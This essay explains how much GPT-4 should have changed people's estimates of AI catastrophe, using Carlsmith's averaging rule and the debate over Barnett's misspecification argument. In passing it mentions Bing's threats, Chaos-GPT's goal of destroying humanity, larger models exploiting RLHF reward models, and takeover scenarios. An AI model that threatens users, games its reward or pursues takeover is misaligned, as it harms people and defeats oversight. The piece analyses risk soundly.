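People who had expected a model like GPT-4 had less reason to raise their catastrophe estimates than people who hadn't, and basic probability theory can be used to calculate how much less. Eight weeks after the release, the philosopher Carlsmith (2023) wrote in *Predictable updating about AI risk* that he had seen, in others and in himself, how many people who were not worried about AI become much more worried after trying a new model. He thought this made sense for people surprised by the progress, but that people who had expected it should have been worried already.

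### Why today's estimate must equal the average of later ones

Suppose someone gives an 80% chance that a future model, GPT-6, will be "scary smart". If it is, they will put the risk of catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Carlsmith uses these numbers to work out what they should say today:

0.80 × 50% + 0.20 × 10% = 42%

A forecaster's present estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they may hold later, weighted by how likely they are to hold each one. If that average were higher than today's estimate, they would already expect the evidence to raise it on average, and they could raise it now.

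People can still predict the direction of a change. The person in the example has an 80% chance of raising their estimate by 8 points and a 20% chance of lowering it by 32, so the expected change is zero.

Carlsmith thinks people break this rule because a distant model doesn't frighten them. Asked today, the same person might guess 20% for a world with a scary GPT-6 and 10% for one without, which averages to 18%. Then GPT-6 arrives and they feel that 50% is right. Carlsmith shows the cost with a bet. Today they agree to sell, for $30, a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe, with the sale going through only if GPT-6 turns out scary. At 20% the ticket is worth $20, so this looks like a profit. Once they are at 50% it is worth $50, and they have promised to sell it for $30. (Nobody could collect on such a bet, but it exposes the inconsistency.)

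The rule also limits how much more worried anyone can expect to become. Let *p* be today's estimate and *c* the chance that it will at some point reach *x* times *p*. Imagine that the person stops revising it the first time this happens. Their final estimate is then *x* × *p* with probability *c*, and at least zero otherwise, so the average is at least *c* × *x* × *p*. Since the average must equal *p*,

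*c* ≤ 1 / *x*

Someone who puts the risk at 1% should therefore see at most a 50% chance of ever reaching 2%, and at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10%. Carlsmith applies this to another philosopher, David Thorstad, who had put the risk at one in five million and later called that figure too generous. With that estimate, Thorstad should see at most a one in 10,000 chance of ever reaching 0.2%. Likewise, someone 99.99% sure of catastrophe should see at most a 1% chance of ever dropping to 99%.

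Carlsmith's estimate failed this kind of check. In 2021 he published a 5% estimate of existential catastrophe by 2070 from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend. He also gave a 65% chance that the relevant systems would exist by then. Dividing 5 by 65 gives a risk of about 8% if those systems exist. This implied that if he were faced with machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he would be about 92% sure that humanity would survive. He realised that he would be more frightened than that. If he expected his estimate to be 20% once such machines existed, for example, his 2021 estimate should have been at least 0.65 × 20%, or 13%. He more than doubled his 5% estimate soon after publishing it.

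Carlsmith had made a similar mistake about language models. He knew about scaling laws and expected rapid improvement, yet was shaken when he tried the latest models, because he had believed the forecast without feeling it. He now tries to feel such alarm in advance. That is right only if alarm is a better guide to the danger than calm reflection, which he admits is a matter of judgement. A passenger who is afraid of flying knows he will think a crash likely once on board, but he shouldn't raise his estimate today because of that.

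### The size of a justified update

The same reasoning gives a formula for GPT-4. Let *q* be the probability someone had given to a model at least as capable as GPT-4 appearing by March 2023. Let *a* be their catastrophe estimate if such a model appears by then, and *b* their estimate if it doesn't. Before the release, their estimate should be *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*. Afterwards it is *a*, so the rise is

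*a* − [*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*] = (1 − *q*)(*a* − *b*)

The first factor measures how unexpected the model was, and the second measures how much difference it makes to the danger. If no such model had appeared, the estimate should have fallen by *q*(*a* − *b*). The table uses invented values of 20% for *a* and 10% for *b*.

| Person | *q* | Before GPT-4 | After GPT-4 | Rise | Fall if no such model had appeared |
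|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader new to the field | 0.1 | 11% | 20% | 9 points | 1 point |
| Researcher who had not followed scaling | 0.4 | 14% | 20% | 6 points | 4 points |
| Forecaster who had followed it | 0.8 | 18% | 20% | 2 points | 8 points |

The forecaster's estimate hardly moves, but it was the highest of the three beforehand. All three end at 20% because they have the same *a*. Someone who says GPT-4 made little difference to them may therefore be more worried than someone who says it shocked them.

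The newcomer's 9-point increase is justified, but most of it comes from evidence that was public before GPT-4's release. Suppose a friend had shown them the Minerva and Flan-PaLM results in December 2022, and this had raised their *q* from 0.1 to 0.8. If those results matter only by making GPT-4 more likely, the newcomer's estimate would have risen from 11% to 18% that month, and GPT-4 would have added only 2 points in March.

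Many newcomers had never thought about the question, so their 20% is a first estimate, with no earlier *q* to compare it with. Carlsmith warns against treating a number produced on demand as a considered belief. Someone pressed for the probability that the next American president will be a potato might say one in 10⁵⁰, then one in 10⁴⁰, without having learned anything in between.

The researcher in the table has a partial excuse for a low *q*. A commenter on *Predictable updating about AI risk* says that between about 2018 and 2021, some people took the public evidence on scaling as a sign that progress would stall. OpenAI had claimed in 2018 that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months. At that rate, a single run would cost about a trillion dollars by 2025, so the growth had to stop before then. According to the commenter, compute was actually doubling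 every six to ten months, and developers got more from it than the early scaling laws implied. DeepMind published this second finding with Chinchilla in March 2022, so a researcher could have learned it a year before GPT-4.

The formula probably raises the forecaster's estimate too much. It treats all models at least as good as GPT-4 as a single outcome, but people saw GPT-4 itself and not something better. Suppose a forecaster gives a 25% chance to a weaker model, 50% to one about as good as GPT-4 and 25% to a stronger one, and would put the risk of catastrophe at 10%, 15% and 20% in those three cases. Their overall estimate is 15%, and it doesn't change when GPT-4 appears. Steinhardt's forecasts were close to this case, since both benchmark results fell in the middle half of his range.

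The gap between *a* and *b* is also disputable and may be smaller than ten points. If GPT-4 had not been released in March 2023, a similar model would probably have appeared within a year or two, so the release mostly showed that AI was somewhat ahead of schedule. Someone who thinks a year's delay would change the risk by one point can justify raising their estimate by at most one point, however much GPT-4 surprised them. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster's estimate would have risen by less than one point even if AGI were certain to arrive by 2070.

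All this supports the view that earlier estimates already accounted for GPT-4. One forecaster said in 2023 that the new capabilities were almost exactly on trend for a scenario he had written earlier, which had an AI takeover in 2027. He had also expected large companies to start racing, and he saw neither development as a reason to raise his estimate.

### When worry can keep rising

A person who grows more worried with every new model may be reasoning well. Carlsmith gives an example from Katja Grace. You are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, a sign after the first mile will tell you so. If there is one, there is a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is now 8%. There is an 80% chance that you will see no sign, which will raise the risk to 10%. So you can expect to become more worried, although you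 will probably survive.

A person who thinks AGI is likely but probably safe is in much the same position. If AI progress doesn't stall, they should expect their estimate to rise over the years and to fall only once AGI has arrived and proved harmless. Suppose AI has to get past three points at which progress might stall, with an 80% chance each time, and the risk is 20% if it gets past all of them. The estimate starts at 0.8³ × 20%, or about 10%, and rises to 13%, 16% and finally 20%. This person has a 51% chance of raising their estimate three times in a row, to nearly double its starting value, without making a mistake. GPT-4 could have been one such step for people who had expected language models to hit a limit.

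This holds only if the traveller cannot hear the size of the waterfall from upstream and each rise in the estimate is modest. If early AI systems give clues about whether later ones will be dangerous, people who think the danger is small should expect those clues to reassure them over time, and continually rising worry is a sign that their first estimate was too low. A traveller who sees no sign but jumps from 8% to 50% has either noticed something unexpected about the river or never believed the 8%.

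In the second case, Carlsmith recommends admitting the error instead of holding the new estimate down for the sake of consistency. The formula gives the change that GPT-4 justifies if the earlier estimate was sound. Someone who said 1% in 2022 and 20% in April 2023 can defend both numbers only if they had thought, in 2022, that the chance of seeing evidence this alarming was 5% or less. Otherwise one of the numbers was wrong, and the arithmetic doesn't show which.

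Estimates also vary with mood. Carlsmith reports that on some days he can't see how things could go well, and on others the argument for catastrophe seems oddly specific. Grace suggested to him that people can hold only part of the evidence in mind at once. Such swings are hard to reconcile with the averaging rule. One commenter on his essay calculated that someone whose estimate moves between 20% and 30% should have given less than a 0.5% chance to its doing so ten times. If a person's estimate regularly moves by ten points, a ten-point rise in the week GPT-4 came out is poor evidence of what they learned from the model.

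### What GPT-4 revealed besides its scores

Someone who forecast GPT-4's exam results could still defend a larger rise, because *q* can differ between observations. They might have given 80% to an exam score like GPT-4's but only 30% to a single model being useful to both lawyers and programmers. If their catastrophe estimate depends on the second fact, the rise is 0.7(*a* − *b*) instead of 0.2(*a* − *b*). The private surprise that Cotra heard about from academics would fit this case.

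The speed of deployment is another possible reason to raise an estimate. Within weeks of GPT-4's release, hobbyists had built Auto-GPT, a program that runs the model in a loop to pursue a goal the user sets, and someone had used it to make Chaos-GPT, whose goal was to destroy humanity. Carlsmith lists these alongside Bing's threats, Google's "code red" over ChatGPT and the Microsoft chief executive's statement that "the race starts today". People worried about AI had long predicted most of this, but in the months around GPT-4's release, Carlsmith could watch what had been an abstract prediction happen.

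Some people had not foreseen how fast AI would progress. One participant in an online discussion that spring wrote that he had expected it to take elaborate engineering to make an AI act on goals, and huge computing resources to run a trained model. After seeing Auto-GPT, he changed his mind about the engineering and raised his estimate. He also took Chaos-GPT as overwhelming evidence that an intelligent system can have any goal, however bad. That inference is weak, since a person had typed the goal in. The episode is better evidence that somebody will give a dangerous instruction to any system that accepts one.

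Deployment is mainly evidence about the conditional risk. A company that connects its model to the internet within weeks may do the same with a more dangerous one. But this argument has its own *q*, and the forecaster with the 2027 scenario had expected companies to behave this way. Anyone making the argument should be able to say what they had expected companies to do with a useful model and how GPT-4's deployment differed.

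### GPT-4 as evidence for lower estimates

The averaging rule requires that evidence be able to lower an estimate as well as raise it. Carlsmith recalls overhearing a person in 2018 say that experiments could make him more worried about AI, but only theoretical arguments could make him less worried. This breaks the rule because experiments could then only raise his estimate. If Bing's threats raise someone's estimate, a chatbot that behaves well should lower it, though perhaps by less.

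Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, made the most detailed case that GPT-4 was good news. He addressed it to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded and whose staff had warned for years that it would be hard to tell an AI what people want. In an essay about wishes, Yudkowsky had imagined a man asking a device to get his mother away from the centre of a burning building. The man doesn't say that she should arrive alive and unburned, so the device can satisfy the request by flinging her out. In a 2017 talk, MIRI's Nate Soares used the example of the Disney film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse tells an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as fictional AI goes.

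Barnett distinguishes two reasons an AI might fail to do what someone wants: the instructions may not capture the intention, or the AI may not be motivated to follow them. He argues that MIRI expected both problems to be hard and that GPT-4 was evidence against the first. If asked to fill a cauldron, GPT-4 would understand when to stop. If asked whether an outcome is good, it openly gives answers about as sensible as an average person's. Developers might soon be able to use a later version as a "human value function", a rule that takes a description of an outcome and returns how good it is. Barnett concludes only that MIRI's staff should think the whole problem somewhat easier than they did, and he doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values.

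Yudkowsky disagreed, replying that getting human values into an AI's predictions is different from getting them into its preferences, and that MIRI had always been talking about preferences. He compared GPT-4's understanding to low-friction ball bearings for a perpetual-motion machine, which would help, but the lack of them is not the obstacle. He added that, if asked years ago, he would have said that a superintelligence would be very good at predicting human text. Rob Bensinger, also at MIRI, conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to be this good with language before it could match people at science in general. But he saw no reason to think alignment was easier, because their argument had never depended on AI being bad at language. Langosco likewise argued that the central problem had always been getting an AI to care, and pointed out that Yudkowsky had written in the essay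 on wishes that a safe genie must share the wisher's values.

The old documents support both sides. In its research agenda, which Barnett quotes, MIRI wrote that a system clever enough to work out its operators' goals must also be built to pursue them. In the same passage, MIRI called it implausible that anyone could write those goals out in full for a machine, even for simple tasks. MIRI therefore treated specification and motivation as separate difficulties.

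How far Barnett's argument should lower an estimate depends on how much of the estimate came from the risk of AI misunderstanding instructions. Suppose someone thinks an advanced AI has a 10% chance of causing catastrophe by misreading its instructions and, independently, a 30% chance of causing one because it doesn't care. Their conditional risk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.7, or 37%. If they cut the 10% to 2% because of GPT-4, it falls to about 31%. Someone who had given misreading only a 1% chance would stay at about 30% however well GPT-4 understood instructions. Yudkowsky's small change of view is consistent if he had also given misreading little weight, but Barnett's quotations are evidence that this was not entirely the case.

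Others doubted that predicting what people want is separate from caring about it. One participant in the debate suggested that GPT-4 is useful because, in a system of its design, predicting what people want and doing it are almost the same thing. Children may learn morality similarly, by predicting how others will react and letting that guide them. The participant granted that a superintelligent AI might draw conclusions from the same training that most people would not.

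Success at GPT-4's level might also not carry over to more capable models. The reward model used in RLHF only approximates what people prefer. Sherjil Ozair, who had worked on RLHF at DeepMind, wrote that larger models exploit the approximation more, so developers have to keep collecting new preferences to stop them from producing nonsense that scores well. This is a milder form of the genie's problem. If it gets worse as models improve, users of a finished chatbot will see the good behaviour but not how much work was needed to produce it.

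The disagreement has continued. "If AIs are trained on human data, doesn't that make them likelier to care about human concepts?", a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that an AI's drives might end up loosely connected to human ideas but argues that caring in exactly the right way is a narrow target. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, much more hopeful, gives about a 70% chance that RLHF will align the large majority of AIs capable of seizing power well enough to remove the existential threat, as quoted in a discussion of "Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk". GPT-4's behavior fits both views, since they differ about systems far more capable than GPT-4.

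An estimate can also already reflect good news. InstructGPT could already follow the intention behind ordinary requests in early 2022, and one later reviewer of Barnett's post thought GPT-3 had been an important update in the same direction. Someone who lowered their estimate in 2022 for this reason had little cause to lower it again in March 2023. A year after the post, Barnett wrote that he had worded it carelessly but stood by its main claim.

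### Estimates that fell or held

Some people who followed AI closely reported lower estimates after GPT-4. One, who was about to join the UK government's new AI safety institute, went from around 30% to around 25%. The main reason was that GPT-4 had led governments to take AI seriously, which this person had not predicted. Their timeline had not changed, and the only capability that had really surprised them was GPT-4's handling of images as well as text. They therefore followed the formula quite closely, adjusting their estimate only for what they had not expected.

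They also noted that language models are not very agentic, meaning that the models don't pursue goals over many steps unless someone sets them up to. For this reason, they worried less about misaligned AI over the next five years and more about misuse. They attributed GPT-4's poor performance as an agent to limited ability, which they expected developers to overcome within one or two model generations. Agents had improved greatly by 2026, so anyone who had lowered an estimate only because GPT-4 was a bad agent should have raised it again by then.

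Another person in the same discussion reported moderately lowering their estimate, for similar reasons. Politicians and the public had become far more willing to discuss AI risk, and ChatGPT had made this person more hopeful that RLHF could teach a model to behave reasonably in normal situations. Shorter timelines offset part of the decrease. These people chose to share their numbers online, so their reports don't show how common such changes were. The AI Impacts surveys are better evidence of that, and their median estimate stayed at 5%.

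The forecaster with the 2027 scenario also became somewhat more hopeful in 2023. He had feared that companies would unite in insisting that AGI was safe and keep governments convinced until it was too late. He thought this much less likely after Hinton and Bengio spoke out and OpenAI itself called for regulation. Another participant agreed that events were going better than their median prediction, but had become more pessimistic. Most of that person's hope had rested on AI progress stalling before human level or on humanity handling the risk unusually well, and both now looked unlikely.

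An example with invented numbers shows how both reactions can be right. Suppose the risk of catastrophe in an ordinary future is 40%. The first person thinks that future is 75% likely and gives the other 25% to a future in which companies deceive governments and the risk is 90%. His estimate is 0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 90%, or 52.5%. The second person also gives the ordinary future 75%, but gives the rest to a future in which AI progress stalls and the risk is zero, for an estimate of 30%. The events of 2023 then rule out both unusual futures, so the first person's estimate falls by 12.5 points and the second's rises by 10, both to 40%. The forecaster gave a similar explanation in his reply, writing that he had already decided by 2021 that the good futures were very unlikely.
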